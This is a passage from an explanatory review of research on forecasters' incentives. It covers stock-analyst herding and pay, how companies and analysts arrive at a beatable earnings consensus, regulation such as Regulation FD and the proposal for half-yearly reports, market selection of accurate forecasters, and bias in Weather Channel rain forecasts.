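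Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, avoided both problems by checking whether the actual result was above or below each forecast. Honest forecasts should be too high half the time and too low half the time, whether they were above or below the consensus. If forecasts above the consensus usually turned out too low, analysts had kept them closer to the consensus than their information justified. Bernhardt and co-authors combined the forecasts above the consensus with those below it, so that the effects of a bad year for everyone would tend to offset each other. They found the opposite of herding, with analysts moving further from the consensus than their own information justified. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, used the same method and found the same thing.

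The contest model predicts overshooting, but analysts who honestly overrate their own research would overshoot too. Yin and Zhang's *Tournaments of Financial Analysts* provides some evidence of a contest. Analysts who were behind partway through a ranking period were more likely than those ahead to make bolder forecasts in the rest of it, especially near the end. Overconfidence doesn't easily explain this, since analysts who are behind have less reason to feel confident.

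Other tests point to herding. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, looked at advice to buy or sell shares and found that prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation was further from the consensus. Investors would react like this if they thought analysts were reluctant to stand out. *Do financial analysts herd?* uses a prediction from game theory that if analysts want to resemble one another, their forecasts should bunch more tightly as more analysts join in. It reports strong evidence that analysts do want to resemble one another. Of the two, the recommendation results are easier to reconcile with overshooting in earnings forecasts. A "buy" recommendation can't be checked against a reported number as an earnings forecast can, so an analyst has less to gain from a bold recommendation and may prefer to stay close to the consensus.

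The pressure to conform is clearest among inexperienced analysts. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that they were more likely than experienced analysts to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and also after bold ones, even allowing for accuracy. The records used in such studies show when an analyst stopped forecasting but not why, so some of these analysts may have left voluntarily. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus and were slower to publish. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, likewise found that analysts were bolder if they had more experience, a better record or a bigger employer. Changing employers may make even experienced analysts cautious. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026)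 finds strong herding after such moves, though no significant overall effect on accuracy.

Economists who forecast growth and unemployment may behave similarly. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that those in *Business Week*'s annual survey made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) tested this on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and found the opposite. The Philadelphia survey publishes forecasts anonymously, so forecasters can't use them to build a reputation, which may explain the difference.

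On balance, established analysts seem more inclined to exaggerate how far their earnings forecasts differ from the consensus than to herd, while newcomers have good reason to stay close to the consensus.

### What gets an analyst promoted

Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, told The University of Chicago Magazine that forecasters earn their pay by improving the firm's image or helping it get clients. Two large studies of stock analysts mostly support this view.

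Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They couldn't see anyone's pay, so they tracked moves between prestigious houses, such as Goldman Sachs, and less prestigious ones. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones about 62% more likely to move down. Optimism also helped, even among equally accurate analysts. Those who usually forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

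Hong and Kubik think brokerage houses valued optimistic analysts because they helped to sell shares. Two further results support this. When an analyst's firm had sold a company's shares to the public, accuracy on that company mattered less for the analyst's career and optimism mattered more. Accuracy also mattered less during the 1996–2000 stock market boom. Hong and Kubik recall that Merrill Lynch lost Jonathan Cohen, a cautious technology analyst who relied on valuation models, and hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow company managers' projections.

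Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011), in *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?*, obtained the pay records of one leading bank for 1988 to 2005. They found no evidence that more accurate earnings forecasts brought higher pay. These did:

- Analysts on the "All-Star" list, which *Institutional Investor* magazine compiles from a poll of fund managers, earned 61% more than unlisted colleagues.
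- Analysts whom the *Wall Street Journal* named as top stock-pickers earned about 23% more.
- Analysts earned 7% more for each million dollars in fees that the bank made from selling the shares of companies they covered.

Some of the All-Stars' pay advantage came from lasting differences between analysts. When the same analyst joined or left the list, pay changed by only 16%. The title seems to have added little to pay, because the difference disappeared once Groysberg and co-authors controlled for how many fund managers had voted for each analyst. Fund managers use similar votes to decide which banks get their commissions, so the bank was in effect paying analysts for the trade they brought in. In 2005 its analysts averaged 140 one-to-one meetings with clients. Its evaluation booklet for analysts covered client ratings, marketing, research output and stock-picking, among other things, but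 not the accuracy of earnings forecasts.

Analysts with unusually large errors, however, were more likely to move to a lower-status bank or stop publishing forecasts. An analyst at this bank therefore had a reason to avoid terrible forecasts but little financial reason to improve good ones. A second prestigious bank's records showed similar results, though smaller brokers without much investment banking may well pay differently.

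Fund managers' votes are a better incentive for analysts than fees from the companies they cover, because a manager who loses money on an analyst's advice can vote for someone else. But managers are asked to vote for the analysts who have been most helpful, and a manager who already has a good forecast may get more help from an analyst's industry knowledge or a quick answer on the telephone than from another forecast.

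### Rules that changed who pays

After the technology boom collapsed, regulators found that analysts had recommended shares in public while disparaging them in private emails. In the Global Settlement of 2003, ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, and two more joined in 2004. The banks had to stop basing analysts' pay on investment banking business, keep bankers out of research decisions and limit their communication with analysts. Blodget and another star analyst, Jack Grubman, accepted lifetime bans from the securities industry.

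Recommendations had already become less optimistic by then. Brad Barber and co-authors found that 74% of American recommendations were to buy and 2% were to sell in mid-2000. By June 2003, 42% were to buy and 17% were to sell. The settlement was only part of the cause, because share prices had fallen sharply over that period and another new rule made firms disclose how many of their recommendations were positive. Ohad Kadan and co-authors found in 2009 that analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares. But they were still reluctant to criticise it, and recommendations overall had become less informative.

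Pay also fell at the bank that Groysberg and co-authors studied, where the median bonus dropped from $940,000 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005. But bonuses had always risen and fallen with the amount of business in the stock market, which was shrinking, so the settlement may not have been the main cause.

In December 2025 the banks asked a court to lift the settlement's remaining restrictions, and the SEC consented. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), the banks argued that the rules now covering the whole industry made special restrictions unnecessary. In *Time to Move On*, Robert Cook agreed with the decision. He runs FINRA, which regulates American brokers and wrote many of those rules.

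From January 2018, fund managers in Europe had to pay for research separately from trading, a reform known as unbundling. Until then, research had come with the trades and the fund's investors bore the cost, so managers had little reason to ask whether each analyst was worth the money. Studies by Yifeng Guo and Lira Mota and by Bingxu Fang and co-authors found that fewer analysts covered European companies after the reform, but the quality of research improved. Guo and Mota also found that inaccurate analysts were more likely to drop out. This is some of the best evidence that analysts' customers will pay for accuracy if research is priced separately.

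Politicians worried more about the loss of coverage, especially for small companies, although Guo and Mota found that most of the loss was among large companies. Britain allowed combined payments again in August 2024, and the European Union gave its members until June 2026 to do the same.

### Do analysts change the companies they follow?

Analysts tend to follow growing companies, so comparing companies that have many analysts with those that have few isn't enough. Mergers between brokers offer a fairer test, because a merged firm with two analysts covering the same company needs only one. Companies also lose analysts when a broker shuts an unprofitable research department.

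In a 2013 study of such losses, François Derrien and Ambrus Kecskés found that companies that lost an analyst cut their investment by 1.9% of total assets, and the money they raised from investors fell by 2.0%, compared with similar companies that didn't lose one. The effects were stronger for small companies and for those that already had few analysts. They argue that investors who know less about a company charge it more for capital, so it invests less.

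Jie He and Xuan Tian used the same kind of accident and found that companies that lost an analyst produced about 18% more patents over the next three years than similar companies. Other inventors also cited their patents more often. He and Tian attribute this to analysts pressing managers for quick results, at the expense of research that takes years to pay off.

A company could invest less and still patent more if raising money became more expensive but managers felt freer to spend it on slow projects. But patents are only one measure of innovation. Bing Guo, David Pérez-Castrillo and Anna Toldrà-Simats found in 2019 that companies with more analysts spent less on their own research but bought more innovative companies and invested more in start-ups. Analysts may therefore affect where companies get new ideas more than how many they get.

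These studies measure the effect of being covered, which is different from the effect of a forecast. When an analyst disappears, so do the reports, the questions to managers and the meetings with investors, as well as one estimate of next year's profits. The remaining analysts may also change their forecasts. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that they became more optimistic after a merger removed a competitor, especially where few analysts remained. (Competition improved these forecasts, whereas competition between rating agencies often made ratings more generous. Companies can't take their business to a kinder stock analyst as easily as a borrower can to a kinder agency.)

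To show that a forecast was performative, a study would have to compare companies with the same coverage whose analysts published different numbers for accidental reasons. The closest evidence concerns share prices. *Analyst Recommendations, Mutual Fund Herding, and Overreaction in Stock Prices* found that American mutual funds tended to buy and sell together after analysts changed their recommendations between 1994 and 2006. Shares that the funds sold heavily after downgrades did badly at first and then did better than comparable shares. The recovery suggests that the selling had pushed prices too low, so the downgrades partly caused the losses that made them look right. It doesn't show that the downgrades reduced the companies' profits. Analysts' forecasts can affect profits more directly, through managers who try to meet the consensus.

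### When analysts use the same AI

Banks now give analysts AI systems that read company filings and help draft reports. If analysts at competing banks use similar models on the same documents, their forecasts could become more alike without anybody herding. Bernhardt and co-authors' test wouldn't detect this change, because they designed it to disregard information that analysts share.

This could make the consensus less accurate even if no individual analyst became less accurate. Suppose 20 analysts' forecasts each have a standard error of $10 million. If their errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the average forecast has a standard error of $2.2 million. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average forecast has a standard error of $7.2 million, and adding more analysts hardly reduces it.

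*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Zhi Da and Xing Huang, reports experiments on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs post earnings forecasts. It found that users who looked at other people's forecasts became more accurate individually but gave less weight to what they alone knew, which made the consensus less accurate. When the website hid the other forecasts for randomly chosen companies, the consensus improved. An AI system that gives every analyst the same good summary could similarly make the consensus less accurate, even if it improves individual forecasts.

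Direct evidence about analysts who use AI is still scarce and doesn't clearly show that their forecasts converge. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examined the adoption of AI tools from FactSet, a financial data company. Analysts' reports drew on 40% more sources and covered a wider range of topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59%. More varied sources should make forecasts less alike, but the larger errors could be similar across analysts or different. The tools have improved a good deal since then.

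Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) repeated a classic experiment on herding among traders, with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their private information and herded less than people had, although they could be induced to herd when herding was profitable. But each model in the experiment received its own private information. Analysts who give the same model the same company accounts may all get the same mistake, even if the consensus has no influence on the model's forecast.

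## How do companies and analysts arrive at the earnings number to be beaten?

Managers have some control over the consensus forecast they try to meet, because analysts depend on the company for much of what they know about it. Most American public companies report their profit every three months as earnings per share. Investors call a result above the consensus a beat and one below it a miss.

### From $1.10 to $1.02

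Suppose that in February analysts expect a company to earn $1.10 a share over the year. In July its managers mention that orders are slow, and the consensus drops to $1.05. In November the managers publish guidance of $0.98 to $1.02. They privately expect $1.02, but analysts settle on the middle of the range, $1.00. The next February the company reports $1.02, which beats the consensus by two cents but is eight cents less than analysts first expected.

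A fall in forecasts during any one year could be innocent, because forecasts ought to fall when orders are slow. It becomes suspicious when it happens year after year. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, found this pattern in forecasts for American companies from 1984 to 2001. Analysts' early forecasts were typically too high throughout the period. In the 1980s, forecasts came down as the results approached but did not usually fall below the results. From 1992, the typical final forecast was too low by about one cent.

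Guidance helps explain the timing. Julie Cotter, Irem Tuna and Peter Wysocki studied public guidance between 1995 and 2001 and found that companies were more likely to issue it when analysts were too optimistic. Analysts revised their forecasts within days of the guidance, and their final forecasts were then more likely to be ones the company could meet or beat.

Guidance of this kind both informs and misleads analysts. In the example, the first eight cents of the fall in the consensus corrected the analysts' mistake, and the last two cents made the forecast too low. The final consensus was still much more accurate than the first.

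### What each side gains

The company gains a higher share price. Eli Bartov, Dan Givoly and Carla Hayn (2002) compared companies whose results were equally good or bad relative to forecasts made early in the quarter. Those that met or beat the final forecast had share returns almost 3% higher over the quarter than those that missed it. So if two companies both earn eight cents less than analysts first expected, the one that persuaded analysts to lower their forecasts enough before the results came out would, on average, have the higher return. The gain was smaller, but did not disappear, when a company seemed to have guided analysts down or adjusted its accounts.

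Investors may have good reasons for this. Bartov and colleagues found that companies that met or beat forecasts also performed better later. If nearly every healthy company can raise its reported earnings by a cent a share when it needs to, investors will suspect that a company that misses by a cent is in real trouble. That suspicion gives managers even more reason to avoid a small miss.

A high share price just after results especially helps managers who want to sell their own shares. Many companies forbid them to trade in the weeks before results, so they sell soon afterwards. American managers who exercised stock options generally had to keep the shares for six months, until a rule change in 1991 let most of them sell immediately. By the mid-1990s, options made up almost half of chief executives' pay.

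Richardson and colleagues checked whether managers sold shares in the 20 trading days after results. When managers were net sellers, the company had met or beaten the final forecast 66% of the time, compared with 54% otherwise. Managers may just sell after good news, but that explanation is less convincing for companies whose early forecasts had been too high, because they had earned less than analysts first expected. Among these companies, analysts lowered their forecasts to a number the company could reach in 27% of cases when managers then sold, compared with 21% otherwise. That gap is only six percentage points, however, and nobody could observe what managers had told the analysts.

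A company that plans to buy its own shares prefers a low share price, so Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) also looked for the reverse pattern, in which managers guide forecasts up and then deliberately miss them.

Analysts who cooperate keep their access to management. They need executives to return their calls, take their questions and meet their clients, and managers have sometimes shunned analysts who published unfavourable forecasts. Cooperation does an analyst little harm, because a final forecast two cents too low still looks accurate. Early optimism does little harm either, since optimistic analysts have tended to get better jobs.

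Analysts can also give their clients good news outside the earnings forecast. Washington University in St. Louis describes research finding that analysts keep their earnings forecasts low enough for companies to beat while putting positive news in the text of their reports and in their share-price targets. This informs clients who read the whole report, but not people who see only the published consensus and don't pay the analyst.

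### Does bunching prove manipulation?

If managers work to reach certain numbers, unusually few results should fall just below those numbers and unusually many just above. In *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (1999), Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser looked for this pattern in the quarterly results of 5,387 companies between 1974 and 1996. They found it at three thresholds: making a profit, matching the same quarter of the previous year, and meeting the analysts' consensus. The consensus was the weakest of the three and mattered only when a company had reached the other two.

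Degeorge and co-authors also tested whether companies had brought forward profit from later years. Among companies that had just matched or slightly beaten the previous year's earnings, the median increase the following year was 8 cents a share, compared with 13 cents among those that had just missed. The slightly weaker companies would normally be expected to do no better the next year, so the difference suggests that some of the others had brought profit forward. The researchers did not run this test for the analysts' consensus, because analysts adjust their forecasts every year.

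Critics have argued that bunching can come from the way researchers handle the data. Many studies divide earnings per share by the share price to compare large and small companies. A profit of one cent becomes 0.2% for a $5 share and 0.02% for a $50 share, but a profit of zero stays at zero. Because companies round their results to the nearest cent, dividing by price creates a false pile of results at exactly zero. Degeorge and colleagues warned of the problem and avoided it by counting in cents. Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in 2005 that dividing by price, along with the choice of samples, could explain the pattern in much of the other research. David Burgstahler and Elizabeth Chuk replied in 2015 that it could not.

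Another difficulty is that researchers have not always found the manipulation itself. In 2003 Patricia Dechow and co-authors found that companies with small profits had used accounting estimates about as aggressively as companies with small losses. But managers can also raise earnings by changing how they run the business. *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (Roychowdhury, 2006) found signs that companies close to a loss offered discounts to bring sales forward, cut spending on things like research and advertising, and made more goods than they needed.

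Making too many goods can raise reported profit because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over everything it makes. Suppose those costs are $100 million and the factory makes and sells 10 million units. Each unit carries $10 of fixed cost. If the factory makes 12.5 million units and still sells 10 million, each carries $8. The $20 million of fixed cost carried by the unsold units is recorded as inventory instead of an expense, so profit for the year rises by $20 million.

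Bunching just above the analysts' consensus is harder to interpret than bunching at zero profit, because either the earnings or the forecast could have moved. In the $1.02 example, the managers guided the forecast down and left the earnings unchanged. Teoh and colleagues cite research by Bartov and Daniel Cohen, which found that companies trying to beat forecasts guided them more often than they managed earnings. Bunching is therefore good evidence that companies and analysts care about the consensus, but it can't show that the consensus changed what companies earned or did.

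### When managers change the business to fit the forecast

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed some in depth. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this meant a small loss of value for the company. Far fewer admitted that they would change accounting assumptions.

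The survey measured what executives said they would do, and its timing may have affected the answers. It took place soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when it was much safer to admit to postponing a project than to adjusting the books. But executives had little to gain from falsely saying they would sacrifice their shareholders' money, so answers this common are hard to dismiss.

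Buybacks offer a way to check what companies actually do. Suppose a company with 100 million shares is heading for a quarterly profit of $99 million, or 99 cents a share, when analysts expect $1.00. Retiring a million shares for the whole quarter would raise earnings to $1.00 a share and, at $60 a share, cost $60 million. In practice it would cost more, because the company would lose interest on the cash, and shares bought halfway through the quarter would count only half as much.

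Heitor Almeida, Vyacheslav Fos and Mathias Kronlund (2016) worked out what American companies' earnings per share would have been without their buybacks, then compared companies that would have just missed the analysts' consensus forecast with those that would have just beaten it. The companies that would have just missed were much more likely to make a buyback that raised earnings per share, and over the following year they cut investment and jobs relative to the others. This is strong evidence that the forecast affected real decisions, because the two groups should otherwise have been very similar, with earnings only a cent or so per share either side of the consensus. It doesn't show that buybacks in general reduce investment, since most companies are not that close to the consensus.

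Research spending is an obvious thing to cut, because accountants usually deduct it from profit at once, while any benefit comes years later. Stephen Terry (2023) found that research spending had grown roughly two to three percentage points more slowly at companies that just met analysts' forecasts than at those that just missed. The companies that just met forecasts also innovated less later. Managers who just missed received lower pay, which gives managers a personal reason to cut research.

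Terry then built a model of the whole economy, in which pressure to hit short-term targets reduced economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. After a century, that would leave the economy about 5% smaller. The comparison of individual companies is more reliable than this economy-wide estimate, which depends on how the model treats managers' motives and the benefits that one company's research brings to others.

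In all these cases the consensus is partly self-fulfilling, because managers give something up to reach it. Doing so could also make next year's forecast harder to reach, if this year's profit came from postponed maintenance or customers who bought early.

### Regulation FD

Until 2000, American companies could legally give much of their guidance in private. Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which took effect that October, barred them from giving important information to analysts or selected investors without telling everyone else. A company must publish the information at the same time if the disclosure is deliberate, and promptly if it is accidental.

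The rule seems to have made private access less valuable. Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy (2010) studied analysts who had attended the same university as a senior manager of a company they covered. Before the rule, the shares these analysts recommended buying outperformed those recommended by analysts without such a connection by about 9% a year. Afterwards the difference almost vanished. Other events may explain part of the change, because the technology boom ended and regulators cracked down on biased research in the same few years.

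Regulation FD still let companies guide forecasts in public, and some continued to do it privately. According to the SEC, AT&T realised in March 2016 that its quarterly revenue would fall short of the consensus. Its investor-relations staff telephoned analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal figures, and the analysts cut their forecasts until the consensus was just below the revenue AT&T then reported. AT&T settled the case in 2022 for $6.25 million, without admitting wrongdoing.

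Most companies still beat the consensus. The data company FactSet found that 83% of S&P 500 companies did so in the third quarter of 2025, compared with an average of about 78% over the previous five years. If final forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, about half of companies would beat them.

However, a high rate of beats doesn't by itself prove that the forecasts are biased. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of earning $1.02 and a 10% chance of a bad year in which it earns 82 cents. Its expected earnings are $1.00, and it would beat an honest forecast of $1.00 nine times in ten. Real results are somewhat skewed in this way. In the data that Degeorge and co-authors used, the median result matched the consensus, but the average fell about five cents short of it because big misses were larger than big beats. But this skew can't explain why forecasts were typically too high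 early on and too low at the end.

### The case for guidance and targets

Managers know more about their company than outsiders do, so a company that says nothing leaves investors to estimate its earnings with less information. Joel Houston, Baruch Lev and Jennifer Tucker (2010) studied companies that stopped giving quarterly guidance. Afterwards, analysts' forecasts of these companies' earnings became less accurate and varied more. The companies did not invest more, although critics of guidance had hoped they would. Many had stopped because they were doing badly, which could explain both results. Even so, the study gives little support to the idea that giving up guidance by itself frees managers to think further ahead.

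Shareholders may also want managers to feel some pressure. A manager who never has to meet a target can spend on pet projects and promise that they will pay off later. In Terry's model, short-term pressure exists because it restrains managers who would otherwise serve themselves. The pressure still slows the economy as a whole, because some of the research that companies cut would have benefited other companies, and shareholders don't take that benefit into account.

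Investors can learn something even from an inflated result. Degeorge and colleagues point out that borrowing profit from next year is risky for a manager who expects next year to be bad. A company that borrows just enough to reach its target may therefore be signalling confidence, and a small profit that managers have inflated could be more informative than one they have not.

These arguments support giving guidance more than they support setting it deliberately low. Managers could give analysts their honest estimate of $1.02, and investors would know more. But a company that did this while its rivals guided low would miss about half the time, and investors used to seeing most companies beat would probably punish it.

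### Would half-yearly reports help?

American companies have had to file quarterly reports since 1970. In September 2025 President Trump called for an end to the requirement, arguing that this would save money and let managers concentrate on running their companies (Ho 2025, *SEC to Revisit Semiannual Reporting After Trump's Call for Change*). On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting each company file one half-yearly report a year instead of three quarterly ones, in addition to its annual report.

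According to Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the SEC estimates that reporting costs a company about $132,000 a year if it files half-yearly and $330,000 if it files quarterly. The paper also reports that more than 63,000 people and organisations sent individual letters by the July deadline, and that about 99% of the letters opposed the change to half-yearly reporting. Many letter writers feared that insiders would have more time to trade on inside information, and that small investors would suffer most.

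The SEC's proposal to give companies the option of reporting semiannually had a good chance of passing, according to Accounting Today's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Option Stirs Friction* (2026), because the commission had three Republican members and no Democrats. But it was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of Wharton professors thought the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harm.

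Studies disagree on whether companies invest more when they report less often. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam (2018) studied American companies that moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970, and found that investment fell substantially as reporting became more frequent. But the SEC cites evidence from Britain and Singapore that reducing the frequency had little effect on investment. Britain is a weak test, because the quarterly statements it stopped requiring in 2014 did not have to contain full accounts, so ending them was a much smaller change than ending American quarterly reports would be.

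The proposal might not remove the quarterly number to be beaten either. Atkins (2026), the SEC's chairman, points out in a footnote to his statement on the proposal that companies would still decide how often to hold earnings calls and publish results. Goodwin reports that many have also promised their lenders quarterly figures, and that analysts and index providers have organized their work around them. As long as a company keeps publishing quarterly earnings, analysts can keep forecasting them, and its managers will have the same reason to put off a project in March. A company that stopped would face fewer such deadlines, but investors might sell its shares if they thought it had something to hide.

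## Do markets keep accurate forecasters and drop inaccurate ones?

Economists have long argued that competition drives out people who get things wrong, even when nobody sets out to remove them. If this holds for forecasters, inflated ratings and earnings forecasts low enough for companies to beat should be temporary. But the rigorous version of the argument is about people who bet their own money, which most forecasters don't do.

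### From surviving firms to surviving traders

In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether the profits come from skill or luck. Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits, since firms that happen to do so will grow. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, note that Alchian's claim was weaker than Friedman's. In Alchian's account, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, which may all be bad.

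Both arguments are about profit, so accuracy helps a firm survive only if it is profitable. A rating agency that made money from inflated ratings would pass Alchian's test. Accuracy is usually profitable for traders, and in 1964 Paul Cootner argued that those who forecast prices best would grow richer, which would give their forecasts more weight and make prices more accurate.

Two hypothetical traders bet every day on an event with a 50% chance of happening. One knows this, and the other thinks the chance is 60%. Each starts with $100 and splits all their money between the two outcomes every day according to these beliefs. On the first day, the accurate trader puts $50 on each outcome, while the other puts $60 on the event and $40 against it. They then share the $200 in proportion to their bets on the outcome that occurred. If the event happens, the accurate trader gets $91 and the other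 gets $109. If it doesn't, they get $111 and $89. After two days, one with the event and one without, the accurate trader has about 4% more money than the other. After 100 days, 50 of each kind, the accurate trader has almost eight times as much as the other.

Blume and Easley (2008) work through an example of this type in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. The market price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so here it starts at 55% and moves towards 50%. The traders' shares of the wealth change exactly as a statistician's confidence in two rival theories would under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.

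Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a general result of this kind. If some traders have correct beliefs and all are equally patient, only traders with correct beliefs survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended it to a wide class of economies with complete markets, meaning that people can bet on every possible outcome. In the simplest case, each trader has a survival index:

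survival index = log β − Σ p log(p/q).

Here β measures patience. In the betting example, it is the share of their money that traders reinvest instead of spending. The second term adds up, over the possible outcomes, how far the trader's beliefs, q, are from the true probabilities, p. It is zero for the accurate trader and about 0.02 for the one who believes 60%. In the long run, any trader whose index is below the highest loses everything.

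Patience can therefore make up for bad forecasts. If the accurate trader reinvests 95% of their money each day and the inaccurate trader reinvests 98%, their indexes are −0.051 and −0.041, so the inaccurate trader ends up with nearly all the money and the price settles at 60%.

Selection can also make prices less accurate. Suppose the true chance is still 50%, and two equally rich and patient traders believe 42% and 60%. The price starts at 51%, close to the truth, because their errors nearly cancel out. But the first trader is more accurate and gradually wins the other's money, so the price falls to 42%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticizes the standard models because in them the market keeps the most accurate trader and loses the benefit of averaging opposite biases.

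Blume and Easley also found that accurate traders can disappear when markets are incomplete. If optimists push up the price of an asset, well-informed traders may sensibly spend more now and save less. Their share of wealth then shrinks relative to the optimists', even though their beliefs are correct.

### What changes when a forecaster lives on fees

A trader who forecasts badly automatically loses money. If a forecaster instead sells forecasts for a fee, the customer bears the loss from a bad forecast, and the forecaster loses income only if the customer notices and leaves. People with better forecasts can't win the forecaster's money by betting against it. They have to persuade its customers to switch, which is difficult if those customers are borrowers who like their high ratings.

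Blume and Easley also assume that traders' beliefs don't affect the chance of each event. In the loan example, forecasts of 5% and 40% both came true, so there was no single correct belief for the market to select.

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 describes selection without assuming that accuracy pays. Let z be some trait of a forecaster, and w its growth, meaning next year's clients divided by this year's. Then

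change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄,

where w̄ is average growth, Δz is any change in a forecaster's own trait, and E means an average. All the averages count each forecaster in proportion to its clients. The first term says that a trait becomes more common if forecasters who have it grow faster than those who don't. The second covers forecasters who change their methods.

In a hypothetical market, two firms start with the same number of clients. One gives flattering forecasts and keeps 90% of its clients each year, while the other gives candid ones and keeps 70%. If z is 1 for flattery and 0 for candour, the covariance in the first year is 0.05 and average growth is 0.8, so the flattering firm's share of clients rises by 0.05/0.8, or about 6 percentage points. After five years it has 78% of the remaining clients, although neither firm has changed its method. If the flattering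 forecasts are right 60% of the time and the candid ones 80%, the average accuracy clients receive falls from 70% to about 64% over the five years.

This calculation assumes that clients who leave a firm stop using forecasts. If they switch to the other firm instead, the flatterer has 73% of clients after five years and never gets above 75%, because some of its clients keep leaving for the candid firm.

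The candid firm could still win if clients bet on the forecasts and paid fees in proportion to their wealth, because the flattering firm's clients would grow poorer and pay less. But they would have to lose about 22% of their wealth a year, relative to the candid firm's clients, to offset the flattering firm's advantage in keeping clients.

When users instead stay because the forecasts are accurate, an improving record may only mean that the forecaster has lost the users it served badly. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that their departure raises average accuracy when the company never updates its prediction system. If a system is right 90% of the time for half its users and 60% for the rest, its average accuracy starts at 75% and moves towards 90% as the second group leaves.

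More choice may not help either. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two platforms compete for users by choosing which AI model to offer. At first they offer different models, each suited to a different half of the users, and the average quality that users get is 0.85. When a good all-round model becomes available, both platforms switch to it and the average falls to 0.84. The loss is tiny and the numbers are invented, but quality falls even though each platform is only trying to win more users.

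### Weather forecasts, which can't change the weather

Commercial weather forecasting can show whether customers' tastes distort forecasts that can't affect the outcome. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected about 169,000 forecasts from the website of the Weather Channel, an American television network, between November 2004 and January 2006. When the site gave a 20% chance of rain later the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

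*The weatherman is not a moron* (2012), an article by Nate Silver, attributes this bias to how viewers react to wrong forecasts. They don't mind if rain is forecast and the day turns out nice, but they get angry if unexpected rain spoils a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told Silver that unbiased forecasts would probably have got the channel into trouble.

Bickel and Kim, whom Rose had also helped, suspected that the software was responsible. The channel's forecasters set the percentages indirectly. They changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program altered the numbers as little as possible to match. The program counted any chance of rain up to 29% as dry, and seems to have treated all those figures as nearly the same.

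Both explanations may be right. The channel had little reason to look for a fault that overstated the chance of rain, because viewers would rarely complain about it. The same-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by 8.6 percentage points in the warmer half of the year and by 2.9 points in the cooler half. This difference fits the picnic explanation, although summer showers are also harder to predict.

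*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) found clearer evidence of catering to viewers in almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. By then, most of The Weather Channel's average bias towards rain had gone, at least in forecasts for the next day and beyond. But the channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain, because it thought people would take this to mean that it didn't know. A 50% forecast is informative, because it rained in only about 22% of the periods covered.

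The government's National Weather Service offered free forecasts that were more accurate than the Weather Channel's. In the cooler months, its next-day forecasts removed 47% of the uncertainty about rain, compared with 42% for the channel's. In the warmer months, the figures were 36% and 33%. Differences in timing gave the Weather Service an advantage in western states, but it also did better in the Northeast, where the timing was the same. Even so, the Weather Channel's website was the country's most popular online source of weather news.

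Convenience probably explains some of the channel's popularity. Its website gave forecasts for nine days ahead, while the Weather Service's main local forecast covered four. But the channel's forecasts for the eighth and ninth days were less accurate than quoting the long-run average every day would have been.

The Weather Service's forecasts were biased too, understating the chance of rain by three to five percentage points on average. Its website usually left out low percentages, which Bickel and colleagues counted as zero. Bias alone is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is trying to please customers. The channel's avoidance of 50% is much better evidence because it was a deliberate policy based on how people would react.

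### Why extreme forecasters win contests

A prize for first place can encourage exaggeration even in a forecasting contest, where there are no customers to please and the organisers score everyone by the same formula. Such a prize seems to have the same effect among stock analysts. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) cites a 2007 study by Lichtendahl and Winkler, who showed that forecasters competing for rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

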